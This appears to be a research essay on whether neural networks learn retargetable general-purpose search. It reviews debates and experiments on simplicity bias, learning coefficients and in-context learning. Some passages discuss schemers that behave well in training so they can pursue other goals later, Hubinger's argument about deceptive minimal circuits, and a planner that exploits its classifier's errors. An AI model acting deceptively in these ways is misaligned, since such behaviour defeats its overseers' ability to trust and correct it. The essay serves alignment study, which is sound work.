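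Sorting is an awkward example for his conclusion, though. Quicksort is vastly faster than shuffling because it exploits the fact that in any ordering, if A comes before B and B before C, then A comes before C. This holds whichever ordering the user wants, so a programmer can give the same routine a different comparison rule and it will sort by price instead of by name just as fast. An algorithm can therefore gain enormously from structure in its problems and stay retargetable, as Wentworth claimed in arguing that heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. Stockfish's evaluation function, by contrast, is a goal-specific heuristic. Xu's argument requires most of the speed-up in a trained network to come from goal-specific heuristics, and neither example shows how common they are.

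Wentworth accepted that narrow tasks push systems toward specialisation, but answered that most of the risk doesn't come from narrow systems. Kokotajlo made the same point, arguing that a large network trained on sufficiently diverse data learns techniques that also work on somewhat different data, and that an AI that couldn't do this wouldn't be general. Xu replied that a general system can still be far better at some things than at others, because it would have learned which intermediate results to predict and which actions are feasible on the tasks it trained on. He thought it was "a huge ask" to expect it to pursue human values as well as it does anything else.

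Kokotajlo argued that if people could retarget all the relevant AIs, those AIs might serve human values well enough, even if inefficiently. Xu thought that even moderate competition would make the inefficiency matter, and compared it to using support vector machines, an older machine-learning method, against a rival with modern deep learning. They were now disagreeing about whether retargeting would be good enough for safety, and both accepted that a general system could pursue a new target to some extent.

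An AI may not need to be general to be dangerous. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that an AI could win a struggle for control of the future despite blind spots like those of Stockfish, which beats every human player. The post describes a position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A beginner can see that the game is drawn, but Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until it looks far enough ahead to reach the rule that ends such games.

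According to a reply under the post, the blind spot has lasted because code for recognising such positions has not historically added enough strength to justify its complexity. The developers accept a change to Stockfish only after it passes a series of test games. People did the selecting here, but the result is what we would expect from Millidge's argument, because a process that selects for average performance tends to leave out an ability that only rare situations need.

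### Where the plans come from

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a different objection to Wentworth's plan. He thought it plausible that a future AI would consider ten plans, or even a million, and choose the best. But he expected that "most of the action is in which plans were generated in the first place", since a system with limited computation can consider only a tiny fraction of possible plans. Changing the criterion for choosing among plans would then have little effect, because the system would keep proposing plans suited to its old goal.

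If the quality of proposed plans follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan, and the best of a million is about 4.9 better. Comparing 100,000 times as many plans therefore gains about 3.4 standard deviations. This is a large improvement if the proposals are already roughly right. But if the goal is to save pawns and the proposals are all plans for winning at chess, even the best of a million may save pawns poorly.

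Another commenter in the thread agreed that a search's success depends mostly on where its proposals come from, and gave AlphaGo as an example. AlphaGo's designers had it choose among whole moves rather than individual muscle movements, and a short series of moves can change the game. The commenter still expected something like retargetable search, partly because comparing a few hundred times as many plans helps with almost any goal, provided the system can judge plans better than chance.

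Wentworth answered that Shah seemed to have brute-force search in mind, and pointed to A* guided by heuristics from relaxed problems. Shah replied that the heuristics that guide A* are very specific to the setting and the goal, and would presumably have to become even more specific in a more powerful system. He then distinguished two possible designs: an AI that contains a search subroutine, which it calls with subgoals that other parts of the system formulate, and an AI that is itself a search and always pursues a single goal.

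Shah saw no reason for the search in the second design to be general. If only one goal ever matters, gradient descent should fill the search with heuristics for that goal. Wentworth said he was imagining something closer to the first design. Shah then wondered what there would be to retarget, since some part of the system would be choosing the subroutine's targets from moment to moment. Wentworth proposed changing only the "outermost call", which sets the overall problem, and still letting the search call itself on subproblems.

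Shah had also asked why gradient descent wouldn't already have given such a system a fixed final target, such as the training reward, if having one does no harm. The idea of the outermost call explains how a system could work with a fixed final target, but not why training would leave that target easy to replace. Shah nevertheless accepted that a learned program could have this design, and agreed that his point about computation didn't clearly count against it. He still expected systems "significantly more tuned to the domains they were trained on", in which search plays a minor part. He also thought that retargetable search was a very specific hypothesis about how intelligence works, and so needed stronger evidence than the arguments he had seen.

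### The case against goal slots

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) questions whether trained networks have a separate place for a goal. It responds to the argument that training is more likely to produce a schemer, which behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later, than a well-behaved AI, because a schemer could have almost any goal while a well-behaved AI needs a fairly specific one. Belrose and Pope think that counting goals tacitly relies on a picture Joe Carlsmith had described in a report on scheming, in which a "goal-achieving engine" is cleanly separable from a goal slot and pursues whatever goal the slot contains.

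They call this view goal realism because it treats the goal as a real component that explains the behaviour. Their alternative, goal reductionism, is that a network learns many heuristics that different contexts activate, and people may then describe the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal. On that view, the network has no separate goal component that could vary independently of its behaviour.

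They argue against expecting a slot partly on the empirical grounds that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from reusable modules trained separately. They quote Millidge on the drawbacks of separation to explain why. They also argue that even a network with an explicit inner objective might not pursue it in any general way, and give the example of a system that plans hospital operations.

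The planner gets $N$ possible plans from a language model. A classifier, trained on past cases, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This is a search by the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, with lawsuit risk as its explicit objective. But the hospital's actions depend on which plans the language model tends to generate as well as on the classifier's scores. If $N$ is small, the system will mostly choose ordinary operations with some extra caution.

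Belrose and Pope expect the system to find plans that exploit the classifier's errors when $N$, the number of proposals, is very large. One such plan would have staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. If the language model proposes a plan like that once in 10,000 tries, the chance of finding at least one is about 0.1% among ten proposals and over 99.99% among 100,000. The objective is the same in both cases, but the behaviour is very different. Belrose and Pope don't expect the system to find a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling surgery, however large $N$ becomes. The classifier learned to tell safe plans from risky ones in historical records, and nothing in those records would make blackmail score better than endless cleaning.

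They concede in a footnote that a real inner optimizer is unlikely to work by sampling plans at random and keeping one. But they argue that any such optimizer would still use an internal score to select among internal computations, and that any other influence on the selection would move its behaviour even further from the inner objective.

The planner has a separable target, since an engineer could replace the lawsuit classifier with one that predicts recovery time. The example is therefore compatible with the fifth premise, but it counts against inferring what the system will do in the world from the label on its inner objective. At any $N$, the planner chooses plans that the classifier scores well, but it avoids lawsuits only where the classifier is reliable.

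Belrose and Pope draw a similar lesson from an old puzzle about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, but snapping at small black dots would have fed its ancestors equally well, so natural selection couldn't favour one aim over the other. The philosopher Jerry Fodor treated this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope blame his assumption that the frog has an inner goal with exact contents. They say evolution and gradient descent only have to produce systems that behave correctly in the situations they are likely to meet. This is less reassuring when the situations change, as in Hubinger and colleagues' example of the red doors.

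### What Wentworth and Belrose agreed on

Wentworth replied in the comments that the essay correctly refuted a common but mediocre form of the counting argument, but that a better form is based on compression. Training favours compact solutions, he argued, and a general search is one, so goal slots would appear for the same reason that large networks generalise at all. He also argued that although training a whole network works best, this doesn't show that the trained network will lack separable parts. Evolution shaped organisms as wholes, yet they turned out very modular, with distinct organs for distinct functions.

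Belrose answered that she had once looked into modularity and found the concept too vague to be useful. She called the compression argument "pretty confused / clearly wrong" and asked for a rigorous definition of search and an explanation of why search would be compact in the sense that matters for neural networks. To the extent that the idea could be made coherent, she thought networks were biased either away from search or only toward harmless kinds of it.

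Wentworth conceded much of this. He wrote that nobody understands general-purpose search well enough to define it rigorously in terms of mechanism, and that nobody understands either search or the biases of neural networks well enough to make a formal compression argument. He was "pretty skeptical" that internal general-purpose search is compressive in current architectures, though he held this view with low confidence. That doubt was one reason he expected most of the danger to come from future architectures that differ in important ways. He also thought the essay's claims about goals were "probably mostly-true" of large language models but "false of humans".

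These concessions weaken the second premise for current architectures. In 2022 Wentworth offered compactness as a reason to expect search in trained networks generally, but by 2024 he doubted that it applied to transformers, the main kind in use. He didn't explain why in this exchange, but one possible reason is Vendrov's point that transformers can't easily reuse a routine across layers.

Wentworth argued that the idea could lack a definition without being confused, since every science began by studying things it could not yet define. He also still thought that his argument from subproblems was a reason to expect an explicit search architecture. That argument is based on the structure of problems, so it can hold in a kind of network where the compression argument fails, provided the network can reuse a procedure. Wentworth noted that language models can already reuse procedures externally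 by imitating a person who thinks aloud.

They also agreed that a system could pursue ambitious goals in the world without containing a search mechanism. Belrose added that search mechanisms are almost always benign. Wentworth would accept that for weaker kinds of search but doubted it for general-purpose search. His compression argument relied on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of which solutions learning favours. A commenter later asked whether that theory supports general-purpose search at all, and how it would support a goal slot.

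## Which kind of simplicity training rewards

Wentworth and Belrose disagreed about whether search is compact, but neither could offer a definition of "compact" that fits neural networks. Computer scientists measure simplicity in several ways, and search looks simple by some measures and complex by others. The third premise of the argument for learned search, that training favors simple solutions, therefore depends on which measure is closest to what training rewards.

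### Program length, running time and circuit size

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

Here $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits, and $U$ is a fixed computer that can run any program. A million alternating ones and zeros have a low Kolmogorov complexity. So do the first million binary digits of π, although they look random. Changing the programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. No algorithm can compute $K$ for every object, because no algorithm can always tell whether a program will finish. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses a version that counts only programs that finish within set limits on time and memory.

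Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A program that shuffles a list until it happens to be in order is probably about as short as a sorting program can be, and $K$ gives it full credit even if it would run for billions of years. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds a charge for time:

$$Kt(x) = \min_p\{\,|p| + \log_2 t(p)\,\}$$

where $t(p)$ is the number of steps the program takes. Each doubling of the running time costs one bit. To see where the logarithm comes from, imagine looking for a program by running all possible programs side by side, with a fraction $2^{-|p|}$ of the time going to each program of length $|p|$. The program $p$ finishes after about $2^{|p|} \times t(p)$ steps in total, and the logarithm of that number is Levin's measure.

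Circuit size is the number of logic gates in the smallest circuit that performs a given task. Signals pass through the circuit once, from inputs to outputs, so each gate acts only once. A program can contain a step once and repeat it 10,000 times, but a circuit needs 10,000 copies of the gates for that step.

### The price of a maze solver

Suppose a network has to solve many mazes, and every route passes 25 junctions with up to four ways to go at each. A direction takes two bits to store, so a route takes 50. A general solver, which works out a route through any maze, takes 2,000 bits, or about 250 typed characters. (The numbers are only illustrative.) Storing the routes takes fewer bits than the solver until there are 40 mazes, when both take the same number. After that, the solver takes fewer, and the difference grows by 50 bits with each new maze.

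This is a small example of the compression argument, but it leaves out the strongest alternative to the solver. In many mazes, a walker can find the exit by keeping one hand on the wall. If that rule takes 100 bits, it is shorter than the stored routes after two mazes, and it stays 1,900 bits shorter than the solver however many mazes there are. The rule works whenever all the walls connect to the outer wall, but if some are detached, the walker can circle forever.

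A network could follow the wall in most mazes and store routes only for the exceptions. This takes 100 bits plus 50 for each exception, ignoring the bits needed to recognise the exceptions, so the solver is the shorter option only after 38 exceptions. If one maze in 100 is an exception, that means 3,800 mazes instead of 40, and another short rule that handled most of the exceptions would raise the number again. So variety favours search only if it includes enough mazes that short rules can't handle. A score that rewarded short routes would also favour the solver sooner, because following the wall often means going a long way round.

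The solver also takes time to run. Suppose it labels the exit 0, the squares next to it 1, the squares next to those 2, and so on until the labels reach the start. The walker then follows the decreasing labels to the exit. In a maze of 200 squares with a route 50 squares long, the solver needs 50 rounds of updating 200 squares, which is 10,000 steps. Levin's measure adds only the base-2 logarithm of that number, $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$, or about 13 bits. This brings the solver's total to 2,013 bits, which is still lower than the total for the stored routes from the 41st maze on.

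A neural network may need far more bits to encode the solver. One layer can update all 200 squares at once, but in most networks each layer has its own weights, so running 50 rounds in a single forward pass takes 50 copies of the updating step. If nearly all of the solver's 2,000 bits describe that step, the copies take about 100,000 bits.

| How the solver runs | Cost in bits | Mazes needed to match stored routes |
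|---|---|---|
| As a program, counting length only | 2,000 | 40 |
| As a program, with Levin's charge for time | 2,013 | just over 40 |
| In 50 layers with separate weights | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| In 50 layers that share weights | 2,000 | 40 |

The network with separate weights also fails on any route longer than 50 squares. The wall-following rule has neither problem, because it computes only one move per forward pass and the walker's position records the progress so far. The rule's advantage over the solver grows from 1,900 bits to 99,900.

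Transformers avoid only part of this duplication. They apply the same weights at every input position, so a layer needs only one copy of the updating step to update many squares in parallel, but each layer still has to learn its own copy. With this solver, training could at least add the copies gradually, because each one lets the labels spread one square further.

In a recurrent network, the solver again takes only 2,000 bits, plus a rule for when to stop. Shaw and colleagues reached a similar result for transformers in general by calculating upper limits on the number of bits needed to describe a transformer that imitates a given program. If the layers share weights and the description compresses them well, the limit is close to the length of the program. If the layers have separate weights and the description does not compress them, the limit grows in proportion to the program's maximum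 running time. A description could shorten a stack of 50 identical layers by specifying one layer and the number of repeats, but that helps the argument for search only if training rewards the repetition.

### A fixed budget for computation

Vendrov rejected the compression argument because training doesn't look for the shortest program. He argued that human programmers often do, since their time costs more than the computer's, and that when running time doesn't matter, the shortest solution is usually an explicit search with a simple objective. Training starts with a network of fixed size, which in Vendrov's example allows 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Training looks for the best approximate solution within those limits. Levin's penalty on running time has no counterpart here, because a network can use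 all its layers without penalty but can't run any longer than that.

Search then uses computation that could go to heuristics instead. Suppose a chess network has enough computation to evaluate 900 positions crudely. It could consider 30 moves and 30 replies to each, or use all of that computation to evaluate the current position more carefully. Program length doesn't determine which approach plays better. Vendrov thought that in modern networks the computation might well be more useful in "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

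Vendrov allowed for several exceptions. His argument concerns search and not control, so training might still produce a network that represents an outcome and steers toward it, as a thermostat does. The argument is also weak where a task has few regularities to exploit. Randomly generated mazes may have no shortcuts, so a network loses little by searching, and even a mild preference for simplicity could lead training to produce search. This agrees with the maze calculation, in which the solver wins once the short rules fail. Vendrov also thought that future training methods might favour short programs if they had to pass a network's information through a narrow channel, as evolution does with the genome. Training spread over many computers with slow connections could create such a limit.

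### Whether the smallest circuit would search

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, considered what would happen if training did reward efficient computation. The essay is about deceptive systems, meaning ones that behave well in training and fail harmfully afterwards. Paul Christiano had suggested that the smallest circuit for a task might never be deceptive, since a deceptive circuit would need extra gates to check whether training was over.

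Hubinger replied by combining many tasks into one. Suppose each task is to classify an image using labelled examples supplied with it. The most efficient way for one circuit to handle all such tasks may be to learn from the examples, by searching for a policy that fits them and then running it. If so, the smallest circuit for the combined task contains a search over policies. The policy that this search finds may be neither small nor safe, because the pressure for small size applies to the whole circuit and not to the policies it searches over. Hubinger accepted that a table of answers would be smaller for a few tasks. But the table grows with every new task and the learning algorithm doesn't, so with enough tasks the algorithm is smaller, just as the maze solver is after 40 mazes.

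Shah asked in the comments, "why not just directly hardcode the policy?" People use machine learning to recognise images because they don't know how to write the program directly, but a direct program would be faster if they could find it. Similarly, the smallest circuit might be one that nobody knows how to find. Shah therefore expected pressure for efficiency to remove the search and leave only its result. If there were several tasks, the circuit could identify the current task and run the right policy.

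Hubinger answered with the example of finding the lowest point of any convex (bowl-shaped) function. There are infinitely many such functions, so no table can cover them, and he would be surprised if anything were faster than a method like gradient descent. Shah agreed about the table but still expected the best circuit to be a combination of very good heuristics, partly because he thought optimizing for a fixed objective is very inefficient on any reasonably structured set of inputs. Showing that tables grow too large doesn't answer him, because his alternative to search is the equivalent of wall-following.

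Another commenter pointed out that Hubinger's proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general, and said the search story was meant to make its premises plausible. The argument gives a reason to doubt that rewarding small circuits would rule out search, but it doesn't establish that the smallest circuit for any real task performs search. Ordinary training also doesn't minimise circuit size, because designers fix the number of layers and weights in advance.

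### What randomly chosen weights compute

Some experiments directly test what kinds of function networks favour. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, took a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output, and set its weights at random. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so each function the network can compute is a list of 128 answers, and there are about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ such lists. In as many as ten billion random draws of the weights, some lists came up again and again, whereas almost none would have repeated if all lists were equally likely.

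The frequent functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a list contains many repeated stretches. Valle Pérez and colleagues explained this with a general limit on probability:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

$P(f)$ is the chance that random weights produce the function $f$, $\tilde{K}(f)$ is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that don't depend on $f$. The formula gives an upper limit on $P(f)$, so complicated functions must be rare, but a particular simple function may be rare too.

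A bias toward simplicity has to be very strong to have much effect, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If the bias is only half as strong, with probabilities proportional to $2^{-K/2}$, then functions of complexity 40 are together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 20. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found that networks with standard random weights come close to this exact cancellation.

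They then weakened the bias by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, and trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs. About $2 \times 10^{19}$ functions fit any training set of that size perfectly. When the target function was simple, the network with the weaker bias made many more errors on the remaining inputs, even though its simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more likely than the average function. Both networks did poorly on very complex functions. Training found roughly the same functions as drawing weights at random and keeping only those that fit the training data. This suggests that much of the bias comes from how weights translate into functions rather than from gradient descent itself.

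In *Why AI works* (2026), Fink found a related bias in stacks of randomly chosen logic functions. With two inputs, there are 16 possible functions. If two random functions of the inputs feed into a third, the result is "always true" in 680 of the 4,096 possible cases and "exclusive or" (true when exactly one input is true) in only 168. Greater depth strengthens the bias. Fink's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026) proves that as layers are added, the outputs first become closer to what random computer programs would produce, and then collapse to "always true" or "always false". With six inputs, the chance of "always true" rises from 0.1% at nine layers to about 30% at 81.

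Simplicity has a narrow meaning in Fink's model, though, because a function's probability depends only on how many of its answers are "true". "Copy the first input" and "exclusive or" therefore each come up in 168 cases, although most people would call copying much simpler.

None of these experiments can distinguish search from heuristics, because they classify networks only by their outputs. A wall-follower, a table of its moves, and a search that happened to make the same moves would all count as the same function. Lempel-Ziv complexity may even be biased against search. It is high for the digits of π, although a short program can compute them. A search can likewise turn a short description into outputs with no obvious regularity through a long computation. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that likely functions tend to have short logical expressions, which is closer to having a small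 circuit than a short program. The results are good evidence that networks tend towards regular behaviour, but a good heuristic produces regular behaviour at least as easily as a search.

### Flat regions and short descriptions

Singular learning theory, on which Wentworth based his compression argument, takes account of a network's weights as well as its outputs. It considers how far the weights can move from a good solution before the loss, a measure of the network's error, rises by more than some small amount $\epsilon$. Leaving out a logarithmic factor, the volume of the region in which they can move is

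$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. A flat solution, one that tolerates large changes to its weights, has a small $\lambda$. For example, if a model has two weights and its excess loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the region is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. In ordinary statistical models every weight adds one half to $\lambda$. Neural networks have many weights, or combinations of weights, that hardly matter, so their learning coefficient can be much smaller than half the number of weights.

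A flat solution also takes fewer bits to describe, because its weights need less precision. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau et al., 2025) derives that the description takes roughly $\lambda \log_2(1/\epsilon)$ bits. For a network with 1,000 weights and $\epsilon$ of about 0.001, this is about 5,000 bits when $\lambda$ is 500 and about 1,000 bits when $\lambda$ is 100.

They tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models, using versions with up to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer possible values until the loss had risen by 0.5, and compared the number of values needed with an estimate of $\lambda$. Over a large part of training, the relationship between the two was almost linear, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. However, both increased as training went on, so the models became more complex and harder to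 compress as they learned.

The theory predicts that a learner should accept more complexity in return for a better fit. It describes an idealised Bayesian learner, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it explains the data. After $n$ examples, such a learner favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of

$$nL + \lambda \log n$$

where $L$ is the average loss per example. In *Programs as Singularities* (2025), Murfet and Troiani apply this competition between loss and complexity to learning programs for Turing machines, which are idealised computers, and they relate a machine's internal structure to its learning coefficient.

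The same formula can compare the two ways of solving mazes. Suppose wall-following has a $\lambda$ of 20 and the general solver has a $\lambda$ of 100, but the solver's average loss is lower by 0.01 because it handles the exceptions. After 10,000 mazes, the solver's advantage in fit is 100 and the penalty for its extra complexity is $80 \times \ln 10{,}000 \approx 737$, so the learner favours wall-following. After 100,000 mazes, the advantage is 1,000 and the penalty is 921, so the learner favours the solver. If the solver needs 50 separately learned copies and each adds 100 to $\lambda$, the learner switches to the solver only at about eight million mazes.

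The learning coefficient and program length look like very different measures, but Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, found a connection. They start from the Solomonoff distribution, which gives data a high probability if many short programs produce it. For a broad class of statistical models, they construct a single program that picks weights at random, generates data from the resulting model, and specifies the weights more precisely as the data grows. The probability that this program produces any given data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the probability under the model itself. It follows that the code length of the data under the Solomonoff distribution is at most

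$$nL + \lambda \log n + \text{constant}$$

again leaving out a smaller logarithmic term. The constant covers the description of the model and doesn't grow with the data.

By this inequality, a flat solution that fits well must have a short code, but a short program need not correspond to a flat solution. The maze solver is a likely example. It is short when written as a program with a loop, but a network without shared layers needs accurately set weights for each of the 50 copies, so the solver's learning coefficient should be large. Singular learning theory therefore supports the view that a Bayesian learner, at least, favors solutions that tolerate imprecise weights, but it doesn't imply that general-purpose search is one of them. It also gives no reason to expect a separate goal slot, since a search with its target spread through the computation could be just as flat.

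### Short programs inside trained networks

Zach Furman takes a more optimistic view in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026), arguing that deep learning finds simple programs composed of reusable parts. His clearest example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where totals start again from 0 at 113. It trained on about 30% of the possible pairs of numbers, quickly memorised them, and did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumped to nearly perfect. Researchers who examined the weights found that the network arranged the numbers around a circle and added them by adding angles.

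Furman also describes an image classifier in which detectors for eyes, snouts and fur feed into a detector for dog heads, and the same edge detectors help recognise many different objects. As indirect evidence, he notes that a network that can memorise random labels still finds a general solution when the labels make sense, and that networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations. He presents all of this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that it doesn't establish a consistent bias toward simplicity. In the addition example, he attributes the change to weight decay, a common training setting that penalises large weights.

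These networks found short, general solutions, but they aren't searches. The addition network computes the total by a formula and selects the matching number, much as any classifier selects a label. Wall-following is also a program composed of simple parts. If Furman is right, networks trained on structured tasks should seldom rely on stored tables alone, but could replace them with either heuristics or search.

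The discussion under the essay gives examples of short programs that gradient descent can't easily find. Furman mentions pseudorandom functions, which have short descriptions but produce outputs that no fast method can distinguish from random ones. If gradient descent could find them quickly, it could be used to break cryptography that depends on them. A Bayesian learner with unlimited computing power could learn them. A reader gives the example of sparse parity, in which a network must determine whether $k$ particular digits out of $n$ contain an odd number of ones. The training time grows roughly as $n^k$. With 100 digits, going from three relevant digits to six multiplies the training time by about a million, although the program becomes only slightly longer.

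### Rewarding short programs directly

Networks might miss short programs simply because ordinary training doesn't reward them. Shaw and colleagues built a training objective that does. It adds the number of bits needed to describe the network to the number needed to specify the right answers once the network has made its predictions:

$$-\log_2 \alpha(h) - \log_2 p(Y \mid X; h)$$

Here $h$ stands for the network's weights, and $\alpha(h)$ is a probability assigned to them in advance, so more probable weights take fewer bits to describe. The second term is small when the network assigns high probability to the correct answers $Y$ for the inputs $X$.

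The choice of $\alpha$ determines which networks count as simple. Shaw and colleagues proved that, for transformers, some choices of $\alpha$ give the best possible compression of any data set, up to a constant, as the network's size and running time increase. They proved this by constructing a transformer whose weights simulate a Turing machine. The machine runs a program supplied as extra symbols before the input. The transformer's description length is then the length of that program plus a constant. The constant doesn't depend on the data, but it can be large compared with the reduction in length from compressing a small data set.

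Gradient descent needs an objective that changes smoothly with the weights, so they also constructed a smooth version with the same guarantee. This version penalizes weights less if they cluster around a few common values or don't need to be precise. Their proof for it uses layers that share weights, which keeps the description from growing with the running time.

Shaw and colleagues tested the objective on parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. A short program can do this for strings of any length by keeping a single bit and flipping it each time it reads a one. They trained transformers from random weights, and also wrote a solution by hand and converted it into weights.

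| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | Not given | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Short description | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Written by hand | Short description | 870 | 100% | 100% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so neither network that started from random weights had learned a general method. The objective correctly gave a far better score to the handwritten network, whose description was more than 3,000 times shorter, but gradient descent never got near that solution.

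Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in an even simpler case, a two-layer network that only had to reproduce its input. Gradient descent again failed to match a handwritten solution. That solution used several distinct clusters of weight values, but in training the clusters merged into one broad range, so the weights needed a longer description. They suggest trying other optimization methods or other objectives with the same guarantee.

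The experiment shows that an objective can strongly favor a short program without leading gradient descent to it. The third premise could therefore hold without the fourth, that gradient descent can reach a search and the network can run it. The evidence comes from small tasks and standard optimizers, so better methods might succeed. Parity also requires only a running tally, not search, so even complete success would have been evidence only for short programs in general. For the same objective to produce a search, searching would have to be the shortest solution to the training tasks, and gradient descent would have to find a considerably more complicated program than the one it missed here.

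## Experiments that vary the number of training tasks

The argument for learned search depends only on variety in the training tasks, not on a special reward for short programs. Researchers can test the effect of variety by training the same kind of network on different numbers of tasks.

Most of these experiments use in-context learning, in which a network works out a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. For example, a language model given three English words with their Italian translations, and then a fourth English word, can often supply its translation. The network might recognise a task from its training, or it might use a method that also works on tasks that were not in its training. With simple mathematical tasks, experimenters can calculate the answers each approach would produce and check which ones the network's answers match.

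### From known tasks to any task

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) used linear regression. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $w$. The network saw up to 16 examples, each with eight random inputs $x$ and a result $y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$, and had to predict $y$ for the next $x$. The researchers drew $M$ lists at random before training and used only those during training. The inputs and noise were fresh every time, so the network could memorise the tasks but never saw the same sequence twice. The main network, an eight-layer transformer, trained on 128 million sequences.

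They compared the network with two ideal predictors. One knows the $M$ training tasks and assumes that every sequence comes from one of them. It estimates $w$ as a weighted average,

$$\hat{w} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_i e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}$$

where $E_i$ is the total squared error of task $i$ on the examples so far and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. No predictor does better on the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, a standard formula that uses no list of tasks:

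$$\hat{w} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

The rows of $X$ are the example inputs, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is the best predictor when $w$ could be any list from the distribution that supplied the training tasks.

For example, suppose the training tasks are lines through the origin with slopes 1 and 3, $\sigma^2$ is 0.25, and the input contains the points (1, 5) and (2, 10), which lie on a line of slope 5. Ridge regression estimates the slope as $25/5.25 \approx 4.76$, so at $x = 3$ it predicts 14.3, close to the true value of 15. The predictor limited to the training tasks picks slope 3, the nearer one, and predicts 9. If the points instead lie on the line of slope 3, that predictor gives the correct value, 9, while ridge regression gives 8.6.

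With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' networks matched a predictor built only from those tasks and performed badly on new ones. With more tasks, their predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression. To find where this change happened, the researchers held the number of tasks fixed and added training data. With up to about 16,000 tasks, more data made the networks specialise further in their training tasks, as expected. From about 33,000 tasks on, more data brought the networks closer to ridge regression, even though specialising would have given a lower training loss.

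Raventós and colleagues also compared the network with a predictor that replaces each stored task with a cloud of similar ones, choosing the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better, so approximate memory of the training tasks doesn't explain this result. The threshold rose only from roughly 16,000 tasks for lists of eight numbers to roughly 65,000 for lists of 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space of possible lists grows exponentially with their length. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a similar transition mathematically for a simplified transformer, in a limit where the number of tasks grows in proportion to the length of the lists.

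These results support the third premise of the argument for learned search, that training prefers simple solutions. The networks learned one short formula instead of memorising a long list of tasks, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. But a network might also fail to memorise because it has too little capacity or training time, rather than because training prefers simplicity.

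### Loss against complexity

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to use the loss and complexity of each solution to predict which one a network will use. They studied regression and two other kinds of task. In one of the others, the network sees balls drawn from an urn, with each ball put back before the next draw, and has to predict the colour of the next ball. Training uses a fixed set of urns. A memorising predictor works out which of those urns the balls probably came from. A generalising predictor counts the colours, adds one to each count, and divides by the new total. With eight possible colours, if six of the first 12 balls are red, it gives red a probability of $7/20$, or 35%.

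In the remaining kind of task, the input contains noisy items with labels, followed by another noisy version of one of them, and the network has to output that item's label. The memorising predictor has stored the label of every training item and ignores the labels in the input. The generalising predictor copies the label of whichever labelled item is most similar to the unlabelled one.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. Networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor, and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. Networks trained on an intermediate number, such as 256 urn tasks, first moved toward the generalising predictor and later toward the memorising one. In this pattern, called transient generalization, a network becomes good at new tasks and then gets worse at them with further training.

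Their formula for the balance between the two predictors is

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

$N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the generalising predictor's. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the description lengths of the memorising and generalising predictors. The network's output should be a mixture of the two predictors, with a share of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ for the memorising one, so memorising dominates when $\eta$ is positive. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the networks. A larger $\alpha$ makes later steps add less evidence, a larger $\beta$ penalises long descriptions more, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the loss.

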